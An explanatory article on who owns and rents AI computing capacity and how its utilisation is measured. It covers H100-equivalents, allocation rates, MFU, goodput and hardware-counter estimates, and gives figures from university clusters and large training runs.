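# Utilisation of privately owned AI compute and how much capacity sits outside public view

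## Who owns, rents and uses AI computing capacity

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. It consists mostly of specialised processors, installed by the thousand in data centres. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the five American data-centre operators known as "hyperscalers", own over 70% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI chips, and much of what outsiders know about the subject comes from its estimates.

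Cloud companies offer some AI computing capacity to anyone who will pay. The rest is private compute, which a company owns or exclusively controls and does not put on an open market. Utilisation is, loosely, the share of capacity that does useful work. Companies seldom publish the full extent of their private compute and publish its utilisation even less often, so researchers, investors and governments have to estimate both.

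### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor made for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so operators put chips into servers, stack the servers in cabinets called racks, and wire the racks together into a cluster, where thousands of chips can share one calculation. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling.

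Jane Street's *A look inside our newest data center* describes a fairly small data centre that the trading firm runs in Texas, with 4,032 GPUs in 56 liquid-cooled racks of 72 and roughly 8,000 km of optical fibre. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who toured it, was surprised that racks occupying a small fraction of the floor space used all the power available from the site's grid connection.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, so a count of FLOP measures work. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second, which measures speed. Dividing work by speed gives time. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, is 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format common in training. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 320 years to do the training, and 10,000 of them would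 need about 12 days. Actual training would take longer because chips never run at their peak throughout.

A FLOP/s figure also needs a stated number format, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 4,614 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers and half that for 16-bit ones. Traditional supercomputing uses 64-bit numbers. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* warns against comparing 64-bit speeds with 8-bit ones, because a machine that reaches a given speed in 64-bit arithmetic is more powerful than one that reaches it in 8-bit.

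Since most large fleets mix several kinds of chip, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, multiplies by the number of chips, and adds up the results:

H100e = Σ (number of chips of a type × peak rate of that type ÷ peak rate of an H100)

One Google TPUv7, the chip in the specification above, counts as about 2.3 H100e (4,614 ÷ 1,979). Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, has 200,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, which count as one each, and 30,000 newer Blackwell GPUs, which count as about 2.5 each. Together they count as roughly 276,000 H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate instead.

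H100e compares chips by their peak rate and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both affect how close a real job gets to that peak. Nvidia's H800, a version for the Chinese market, has the same peak rate as the H100 but slower memory and links. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, therefore assume a lower utilisation for it. Two fleets with equal H100e can differ considerably in how much work they do.

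Companies often describe their capacity in watts rather than chips. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, because other server components, the network and the cooling also need power. The number of chips in a "one-gigawatt" site therefore depends on which equipment the gigawatt covers.

### Experiments, final training runs and inference

AI developers use their chips mainly for inference, final training runs, and research and experiments. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. A final training run is the long calculation that produces a model the company releases. Research and experiments cover nearly everything before that run, including smaller-scale trials, generating artificial training data, testing ideas, and training whole models that are never released.

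Public discussion tends to divide AI compute into only "training" and "inference", which hides how much is spent on experiments. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Only around $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange ($141 million and $216 million respectively, over roughly a year). They converted estimates of the FLOP behind each company's released models to dollars, using an assumed chip efficiency and hourly price. By this method, final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI.

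Three companies are a small sample, and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Still, final runs would remain the smaller part of spending unless the shares were wrong by a factor of two or more. Because the shares measure spending, they don't show how computation was divided. A dollar of experiments probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar of final training, since chips sit idle while experimenters wait between runs, restart failed jobs and look for bugs.

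The split between R&D and inference also changes over time. By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer that controls its chips can shift them from one use to another without changing anything about the building.

### Owners and users

The owner of a cluster controls the chips, and the user runs work on them. They are often different companies.

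OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable models, but they own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer and smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google until 2026, when it added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Microsoft itself rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers.

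Who counts as the user is also sometimes unclear. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the model runs on chips that Microsoft controls. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from such sales and did not pay for the chips. In comparable arrangements, Anthropic pays for the chips and books all of the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows each company's own accounting, which may shift the estimates for the two developers by 10 to 25%.

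Google and Meta own enormous fleets of AI chips, but their AI laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, get only part of them. Google rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and uses others for search and advertising. Meta runs large recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Google's parent company has said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes businesses' use of DeepMind's own Gemini models, so the figure does not cleanly separate DeepMind's share from the rest. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at between a third and two thirds, and says the estimate involves guesswork. Treating Google's whole fleet as DeepMind's probably overstates the laboratory's compute by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

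SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026, owns computing capacity, has its own AI laboratory and rents capacity to that laboratory's rivals. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and later signed further deals with Google and the start-up Reflection AI. SpaceX had struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other sites, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

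Other owners do not rent out their chips. XTX Markets, a trading firm with 300 employees, says its research cluster has over 25,000 GPUs, which it uses to forecast prices. XTX Markets' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026), a set of slides marked confidential but available on the Bank of Canada's website, describes all of the firm's computers as "privately owned and maintained". Because there is no rental contract to report, outsiders have only what the firm chooses to publish. The slides mention "H100/A100 GPUs" without giving the mix, and the A100 is older and slower, so outsiders cannot calculate a precise H100e figure. Epoch AI's ownership estimates place businesses that buy their own chips for control or data privacy in a residual category called "Other".

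### What "outside public view" can mean

People who talk about hidden compute may be asking any of six questions, and answering one often does not answer the others.

- Do the chips exist? Analysts mostly work from the revenue that chip makers report. A sold chip may still be in a crate, however. CoreWeave disclosed a gap of about three months between delivery of its hardware and the first income from it, which it later cut to weeks. This gap is part of the deployment lag, the time from a chip's sale to its first productive use.
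- Who owns them? Joint ventures and outside investors complicate the answer. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will have co-owners, for example. Epoch AI applies no strict legal test and looks for the company in control.
- Where are they? Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers a minority of the estimated world stock. The remainder is unlocated capacity, meaning chips that analysts know from sales figures but have not matched to a mapped site. Nobody need be concealing them.
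- Who uses them? An Amazon campus in Indiana is widely reported to serve Anthropic. For another Amazon site, in Mississippi, the same claim rests on at least one industry analyst, and it is less clear that Anthropic has the place to itself.
- For what? In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said that it would train frontier models there. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000.
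- How intensively? When Epoch AI lists compute as "used" by a developer, it means chips available to that developer, some of which may be idle at times. It does not model utilisation.

Colossus 1 shows how much can be known about a data centre without knowing how it is used. Its chips, owner, location and tenant are public knowledge, and Epoch AI follows the site closely enough to have noted the removal of its air-cooled chillers in February 2026. Yet the user changed within about a month of the May announcement while the owner and estimated capacity stayed the same. Photographs of the site would not show whether Anthropic is training a model there or serving customers, or how many hours a day the chips are busy. Only people with access to the machines can know that. For instance, in one of its rental arrangements, Google Cloud lets TPU customers see the utilisation and health of the chips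 they have reserved.

### Why idle chips are costly and why firms keep some anyway

Most of a chip's cost is incurred whether or not the chip is used. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion. Spread evenly over six years, that is about $5.9 million of depreciation a day. Six years is a common assumption for such equipment, though it is short for the building.

Switching off an idle H100 saves perhaps a tenth of what the chip could have earned in rent. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts at full load, which costs 13 cents an hour at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Three-year rentals of the same chip went for about $1.30 an hour in August 2025. Switching the chip off also leaves unused the grid connection that the owner secured for it.

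Scarcity further raises the cost of leaving GPUs idle, because an owner with paying tenants forgoes rent for every idle hour. Rental prices per GPU-hour had risen by about 30% in 2026 by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" could get them fired, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

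Still, full use at every hour is not a sensible target. Demand for inference rises and falls with the working day. Anthropic's busiest period runs from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, when Europeans and Americans are both at work, and the company responded by making use in those hours count more against subscribers' limits (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). A fleet large enough for that peak has idle chips at night unless the operator finds other work for them. Researchers also test more ideas when they don't have to wait for a free chip.

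A job spread over thousands of chips also needs spares at hand because hardware breaks. Google Cloud advertises a mode that gives TPU customers all of their reserved capacity with "no hold-backs", which implies that it ordinarily keeps some back.

The largest reserves of spare capacity may come from construction, because companies have to start building data centres before they need them. XTX is building its own in Finland because its needs have outgrown what it can lease. In a statement carried by Data Center Dynamics' *XTX Markets to build data center campus in Kajaani, Finland*, the firm said, "We are building ahead of our needs".

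## How utilisation is defined and calculated

Operators use the word "utilisation" for several ratios. Some measure how many chips have a job, others how fast the chips calculate, and others how much of the calculation survives crashes and restarts. A cluster can score 96% on one ratio and 32% on another in the same month.

### Availability and allocation rate

A chip-hour is one chip for one hour. Availability is the share of installed chip-hours in which the chips are working and ready for jobs. The allocation rate is the share of available chip-hours that the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, has allocated.

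availability = available chip-hours ÷ installed chip-hours

allocation rate = allocated chip-hours ÷ available chip-hours

Multiplying the two gives the allocated share of everything installed. The University of Chicago's *Utilization*, a public dashboard for a computing cluster, lists both versions under the same name: 77.7% "of available" and 73.5% "of installed" for the year to date. The second is lower because its denominator includes hours when hardware was down or in maintenance.

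Neither ratio shows whether the free chips suit the jobs in the queue. A training job may need thousands of chips in one connected block, and it cannot start if the free ones are spread across several data centres. The allocation rate also doesn't show what the chips are doing. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's TPUs, points out that a chip counts as allocated while it waits for data or runs badly optimised code. A job that keeps losing its progress to interruptions can also show a high allocation rate.

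### Device activity

Operators check whether an allocated chip is busy by reading counters on the chip itself. The most common reading on Nvidia hardware is "GPU utilization", which Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines as the percentage of a sample period during which one or more kernels (programs running on the GPU) were executing. Each sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second.

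This definition leaves out how much of the chip the kernel occupies. Nvidia's A100 has 108 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). A kernel that keeps just one of them busy all the time gives a reading of 100%, as does a kernel that keeps all 108 busy. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) demonstrated this in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* by running an endless loop on different numbers of an A100's SMs and comparing the standard reading with a finer one called SM activity.

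SM activity is the share of time in which an SM has at least one group of threads active, averaged over all the SMs. A kernel scores 20% if it occupies a fifth of the SMs for the whole period or all of them for a fifth of the period. Threads count as active even while they wait for data from memory. According to Nvidia's *Profiling*, a guide to these counters, SM activity of at least 80% is necessary but not sufficient for effective use of a GPU, and a value below 50% probably means ineffective use. A narrower counter, tensor activity, covers only the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices.

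A completely stalled job can still show high utilisation. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Samsung SDS that froze for three hours on 16 GPUs. One GPU had received slightly less data than the others, finished early and began to save the model, while the other fifteen were still waiting to exchange results with it. Throughput was zero, yet those fifteen showed 100% utilisation because the communication program they were stuck in is itself a kernel. The stall was visible in their power draw, which had dropped from around 1,000 watts per GPU to about 190. The Samsung engineers now monitor power instead of utilisation.

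For inference, *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) proposes replacing the single utilisation percentage with eight measures. A low percentage may come from slow memory, matrices whose shape doesn't suit the chip, or several other causes, each of which needs a different fix.

### Model FLOP utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) starts from the work that a job completes. It compares the arithmetic that the model requires with the most that the chips could have done in the same time:

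MFU = (FLOP per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

A token is a word or piece of a word. An operator can easily measure tokens per second, and the peak comes from the chip's specification. The FLOP per token are calculated from the model's design. For training, the usual approximation is six times the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* as follows.

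1. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. Each parameter multiplies one input, and the chip adds the product to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter.
2. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the model to reduce its error. This costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP per parameter.

The appendix to *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains why the backward pass costs double. For each layer of the model, the software has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them. It also has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the correction back to the layer before. Each calculation takes as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The total is therefore 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives the formula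 for training:

MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The measure comes from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows that paper in its own calculations. PaLM's version adds a term for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text, because the factor of 6 doesn't include it. The computation needed for attention grows with the length of the text.

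The omission matters more for longer texts. *CWM* gives the extra computation per token as 6 × text length × layer width × number of layers. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, attention adds about 8% to the simple formula's 420 billion FLOP per token when texts are 8,192 tokens long. When texts are 131,072 tokens long, it adds more than 120%, so the simple formula would miss over half of the computation.

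Analysts also disagree about how to count the computation used for attention. A model that predicts the next token needs to compare each token only with earlier ones, which is half of all possible pairs. PaLM's formula counts every pair. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which describes the training system of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports utilisation for the same run on 2,048 GPUs as 43.7% counting all pairs and 38.9% counting only the necessary half.

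Recomputation causes another discrepancy. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. MFU excludes this repeated work because the model itself does not require it, but a related measure, hardware FLOP utilisation, includes it. If the software repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6, so a job with an MFU of 40% has a hardware FLOP utilisation of about 53%. The gap is smaller when the software repeats less. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) presents a method that repeats very little, and reports an MFU of 56.3% and a hardware FLOP utilisation of 57.0% for a model with a trillion parameters.

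MFU also depends on which peak is used in the denominator. Dividing by an H100's 8-bit peak instead of its 16-bit peak halves the MFU. The choice of which time to count matters too. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, analyses recordings of jobs on TPUs and divides by only the time the chips spent doing the model's arithmetic, so pauses between those operations do not lower the result.

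### Mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and inference

The factor of 6 assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks, so most parameters are unused for that token and the formula needs the number of active parameters instead. Beam, a model from Reflection AI, has 501.3 billion parameters in total and 23.4 billion active per token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady training, based on the active parameters. Using the total would give an MFU of about 450%, which is impossible. An outsider who knows only a mixture-of-experts model's total size therefore cannot calculate its MFU.

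Reinforcement learning divides the work among several kinds of machine. The model attempts tasks, and the training software then adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeeded. During about four weeks of this training, Beam produced over 100 million attempts on a cluster of some 10,500 GPUs. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, at roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, while learning from it takes 6. In Reflection's system, separate sets of chips generate the attempts and update the model, and in some cases another model judges the results. The chips that update the model can run short of completed attempts, and an attempt can pause while the model waits for a program it has called. The MFU of the updating chips is a poor guide to the rest of the system, so Reflection treats the overall rate of progress separately.

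Inference needs only the forward pass, so its factor is 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Memory is the bigger complication, because a chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from its memory to produce one token, and reading is slow compared with arithmetic. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second but reads only about 1.6 trillion bytes a second. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs 2 FLOP, so the chip performs one FLOP for every byte it reads. An A100 that answers a single request at a time therefore cannot exceed about 0.5% of its peak, however good the software.

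Operators get around this by processing many requests together, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that, in tests on one H100, this raised an audio model's MFU from about 0.1% to about 10% and its output from 53 to 5,695 tokens per second. A smaller model in the same tests produced the most tokens per second but reached an MFU of only 3.3%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that when memory limits speed, the standard "GPU utilization" reading can stay high while MFU falls. An MFU of 10% would be poor for most large training runs but may be reasonable for inference.

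### Goodput

MFU describes how fast a job runs while it is running, whereas goodput describes how much of the elapsed time leads to progress the operator keeps. Large training jobs save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. When a chip fails, the whole job usually has to stop, return to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since.

goodput = time spent on training steps that remain in the final run ÷ total elapsed time

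Beam's main training run lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and had a goodput of 77.0%. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, typically taking just under ten minutes each time to complete its first new step. The lost time also includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. Leaving those days out would raise the goodput to about 83%. The cluster may have been doing useful work on those days, so a job's goodput can understate how well its owner used the chips.

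The job also ran slowly after each restart, taking a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. Reflection counts this as a loss of MFU and not of goodput, so it reports a second MFU of 18%, averaged over all the steps the job executed. Multiplying 77% by 18% gives about 14%, a rough estimate of the share of the chips' peak that went into the finished model over the 21.9 days. Using the steady-state MFU of 21% would give 16%, because it would treat the slow periods as if they ran at normal speed.

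### Google's ML Productivity Goodput

Wongpanich and colleagues extend goodput from a single job to an entire fleet. Their measure, ML Productivity Goodput (MPG), is a product:

MPG = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

- Scheduling goodput is the chip-time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once, divided by the fleet's total chip-time. If a job needs 1,000 chips and has 999, the allocation rate counts the 999 as in use, but scheduling goodput counts none of them.
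- Runtime goodput is the chip-time that produces saved progress, divided by the chip-time in which jobs have all their chips. Time spent on starting up, waiting for data or doing work that a crash later wipes out lowers it.
- Program goodput is the time that the calculation would take at the chips' theoretical peak, divided by the time it actually takes. It resembles MFU. Google works out the ideal time from the model's computation before any software has optimised it, so a better optimiser raises the score and cannot shift the target.

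The top of each fraction is in effect the bottom of the next, so most terms cancel. This leaves the ideal time for all the work that jobs saved, divided by the fleet's total chip-time.

Improving one factor can lower another, so a team that looks only at runtime goodput may mistake an improvement for a setback. Suppose a job spends 90 hours calculating and 10 hours starting up and saving checkpoints, which gives a runtime goodput of 90%. If better code halves the calculation time to 45 hours, the job finishes in 55 hours instead of 100, but runtime goodput falls to 82% because the same 10 hours are now a larger share of the total.

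Google applied the measure to the TPUs that run its internal work. Scheduling goodput was above 95% for jobs of every size, and highest for the largest and smallest. The researchers attribute this to how the scheduler makes room for urgent work. It tends to evict medium-sized jobs, because restarting a very large one wastes a lot of computing time. Small jobs often finish before they can be evicted, and those that are evicted are easy to place elsewhere.

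For the other two factors, the researchers mainly describe trends, and they label some of their charts "notional". Runtime goodput was higher for training than for serving users, probably because user demand fluctuates. It varied most for bulk inference, which processes large amounts of data with no user waiting. There it fell for several months as models outgrew single chips and had to be split across several. Program goodput tends to be low when a new type of chip arrives, rise as engineers adapt their software, and decline as the chip nears retirement.

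Google treats most of the absolute values as proprietary. Scheduling goodput is above 95%, so scheduling can account for only a small part of the fleet's losses. The rest depends on runtime and program goodput, but the paper does not give fleet-wide levels for either.

### Estimating utilisation from hardware counters

MFU and program goodput both require someone to work out how much arithmetic each model needs. When Nvidia reviewed a group of its own clusters, only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU at all. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, therefore developed a substitute that needs no information about the model. They call it Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU):

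OFU = tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI is matrix multiplication, which runs on a chip's tensor cores. The share of clock cycles in which those cores are active is therefore a fair estimate of how much of its peak the chip achieves per cycle. But chips lower their clock speed to limit heat and power, which leaves fewer cycles in each second. The second factor, actual clock speed divided by maximum clock speed, corrects for this. An H100's tensor cores run at up to 1,830 megahertz. If they are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 1,464 megahertz, the OFU is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

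The correction also shows that a chip may be unable to reach its advertised peak. An H100 has 132 SMs, each of which can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle. At 1,830 megahertz, that comes to the advertised 989 trillion operations per second. But during one long matrix multiplication, the clock averaged only 1,352 megahertz. At that speed, tensor cores in constant use would reach just 74% of the peak.

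Pedersen and colleagues first checked OFU against 3,500 matrix multiplications for which they knew the exact amount of arithmetic. OFU was usually one to three percentage points too high, mainly because GPUs process matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill incomplete blocks with zeros, which adds unnecessary arithmetic. After they corrected for this, at least 95% of the results for every chip and number format were within two percentage points of the correct value.

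They then compared OFU with reported MFU for 608 real training jobs, which used between 8 and 5,888 H100s each. The correlation over all 608 jobs was r = 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It rose to 0.78, the figure given in the paper's abstract, once the researchers excluded 82 jobs for which the training software had miscounted the FLOP.

Excluding them seems justified because the errors were in the MFU figures. One 288-GPU job had a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but its OFU was 26%. It was training a mixture-of-experts model that compresses data before passing it to the experts, and the software had calculated the experts' work as if there were no compression. Even after correction, the job's MFU was 18%, well below its OFU. However, the researchers found these errors by looking for the largest disagreements between MFU and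 OFU, so 0.78 is probably somewhat too favourable.

MFU averaged 25.1% and OFU 25.0%, but the two differed by about six percentage points for individual jobs. OFU therefore seems more reliable for tracking a fleet, or for noticing a change in one job, than for ranking jobs of similar efficiency.

In one such case, a laboratory was training an experimental robot model on 256 H100s. The counters showed a lower OFU than the team expected but not the cause, so the team recorded in detail what the software was doing. They found that someone had left a debugging option on in the shared code. It made the chips' ordinary processors exchange checking messages every time the GPUs communicated, which left the tensor cores idle for most of each step. Removing the option raised OFU 2.5-fold.

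OFU counts arithmetic whether or not it is useful. For a model that generates video, OFU was 34% and reported MFU was 26%. The software was repeating its forward passes to save memory, and counting that extra work raised the MFU to 33%. OFU also counts work that tensor cores redo after a crash.

MFU and OFU can also change while chips work at about the same rate. In a training run on 6,144 GPUs, Nvidia's engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers only. The chips still completed about as many operations per second, but both measures rose because the chips' peak rate is lower for 16-bit numbers.

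### A worked example

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, for 30 days. The chips are available 96% of the time, and the scheduler allocates 90% of the available time to jobs. The company keeps the progress from 92% of the allocated time. During that time, the jobs have an MFU of 40%.

| Stage | Share of previous stage | Chip-hours | Share of installed capacity |
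|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | – | 7,200,000 | 100% |
| Available | 96% | 6,912,000 | 96% |
| Allocated | 90% | 6,221,000 | 86% |
| Productive | 92% | 5,723,000 | 79% |
| Equivalent time at peak speed | 40% | 2,289,000 | 32% |

The company could truthfully describe the cluster as 96%, 86%, 79% or 32% utilised. It could also quote the allocation rate of 90%, or a "GPU utilization" reading close to 100% for the chips with jobs.

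Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the chips could in theory perform 10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP. The useful output is 32% of that:

2.56 × 10^25 × 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.40 ≈ 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP

If the MFU were 20%, the output would be half as large, and the first three utilisation figures would not change at all.

Turning the MFU formula around shows how quickly such a cluster could train a model. Suppose that all 10,000 chips train a model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, at an MFU of 40%:

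tokens per second = 0.40 × 10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 9.4 million

At that speed, 30 days without interruption would be enough to process about 24 trillion tokens. The losses in the table reduce that to about 19 trillion. An outsider who knew the number of tokens, the size of the model, the number and type of chips and the length of the run could work backwards to the 32% in the last row, but could not tell how much of the shortfall came from broken chips, empty queues, crashes or slow code.

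## What cluster logs and surveys report

Operators can trace these losses in their scheduler and chip logs. Universities publish such logs fairly freely, while companies mostly publish figures for training runs they have chosen to write about. For ordinary businesses, the main evidence is a survey and a software vendor's monitoring data.

### University clusters

The 77.7% allocation rate on the University of Chicago dashboard amounts to 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date. The dashboard's percentages imply that the cluster had about 1.1 million GPU-hours installed. Downtime accounted for roughly 60,000 of these, and about 230,000 more were available but unallocated.

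The cluster does not yet run software that reads its chips' activity counters. UChicago DSI's *Methodology*, which explains the dashboard, warns that the scheduler records a job that reserves eight H100s but runs on only one the same way as a job that keeps all eight busy. The chips were therefore busy for at most 77.7% of the available time.

Sheinberg and colleagues read the counters on 319 A100 GPUs at Princeton University ten times a second over ten days in autumn 2024, and published their paper in 2026. Half of the 7,399 jobs averaged less than 5% SM activity, which measures how much of a chip's processing units a job occupies, but SM activity across the whole cluster was 29%.

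The two numbers differ because the 5% figure weights every job equally, while the 29% figure weights every chip-hour equally. The 29% figure is therefore the better one for questions about capacity. One job in seven ended within a minute without using its GPU, but together those jobs took up only 0.02% of the reserved time. Long jobs used their chips more heavily, and 33% of single-GPU jobs that ran for more than eight hours averaged above 50% SM activity, compared with 10% of all single-GPU jobs.

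The chips were idle even though users waited a median of nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Each job reserved whole GPUs, so nobody else could use the parts it left idle. Chemistry and chemical and biological engineering accounted for 61% of the reserved time and computer science for only 5%, so the cluster is a weak guide to how AI companies run theirs.

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, studied a university cluster that specialises in AI. They recorded 756 GPUs every second for 31 days in February and March 2026, looking for a state they call "execution-idle". A GPU is execution-idle when it has a program loaded but, for at least five seconds, its compute and memory readings stay below 5% and its links carry less than one gigabyte per second.

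In jobs lasting two hours or more, GPUs were active for 61% of the time and execution-idle for 15%. For the other 24% they had no program loaded, for example because the job was still downloading a model. When a program was loaded, GPUs were execution-idle for a little under a fifth of the time and used 10.7% of their energy in that state. The time share rises to about 24% if the cut-off for counting a pause is one second and falls to about 16% if it is ten seconds.

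An execution-idle GPU draws far more power than an empty one because it keeps its clock speed high, ready for the next piece of work. In one job, an L40S GPU drew around 110 watts while execution-idle and 35 watts after the program ended. In a separate test, power was still elevated after 34 minutes. The wasted electricity cost the university an estimated $944 for the month, which is not much for 756 GPUs. The lost chip time probably cost more, because electricity is cheap compared with renting a chip.

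GPUs that served live requests were idle for 61% of the time they had a program loaded, compared with 12–13% for training and bulk inference. A model has to stay in a GPU's memory to answer quickly, even when no requests are coming in.

The Chicago, Princeton and execution-idle figures could all be true of a single cluster. If a scheduler allocates 78% of chip-hours and the allocated chips average 37% SM activity, the whole cluster averages 29%. The allocated chips could be idle for a fifth of the time and partly occupied for the rest. Half of all jobs could still average below 5% if most of those jobs were short. The actual clusters have different chips and users, so multiplying their figures would not describe any of them.

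### Large training runs

Large training jobs keep their chips much busier than small jobs do. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that a single tenant uses to develop language models. Jobs that used 17 to 32 servers had a median GPU utilisation of 98.4% and spent 1.1% of their time below 20% utilisation, while small jobs spent most of their time below that level. Most jobs were small, but large jobs used most of the GPU time, as earlier studies also found in other big clusters.

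A reading of 98.4% shows only that the chips were nearly always running something. Several companies have also published figures close to goodput, which counts only the progress the operator keeps. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which collects failure statistics from several operators, reports more than 90% for Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024. It also reports 97% for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, over three months on 9,600 GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) defines ByteDance's measure as productive training time divided by total elapsed time.

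The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a lower goodput of 77.0% for Reflection AI's training run of Beam. Goodput was 73.2% over the first four-fifths of the training steps and rose to 92.3% after Reflection relaunched the job with a batch of fixes. Later training stages, which lasted one to three days, reached 81% and 86%.

All of these runs went well enough for someone to write them up. Developers seldom report on runs they abandon, so the published figures probably overstate utilisation across the industry.

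*Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that the largest advertising models in one company's fleet spent only 50–60% of elapsed time training on new data. These models need continual retraining as people's behaviour changes, and their GPUs sit idle while each job starts or recovers. In six benchmarks with deliberate failures, the share of time spent training ranged from 59% to 85% before optimisation.

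Published MFU figures are much lower than goodput. MFU averaged 25% across 608 training jobs at Nvidia, and Beam's steady rate was 21%. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40%. By that standard, DeepSeek did well at 39–44% and Reflection did badly.

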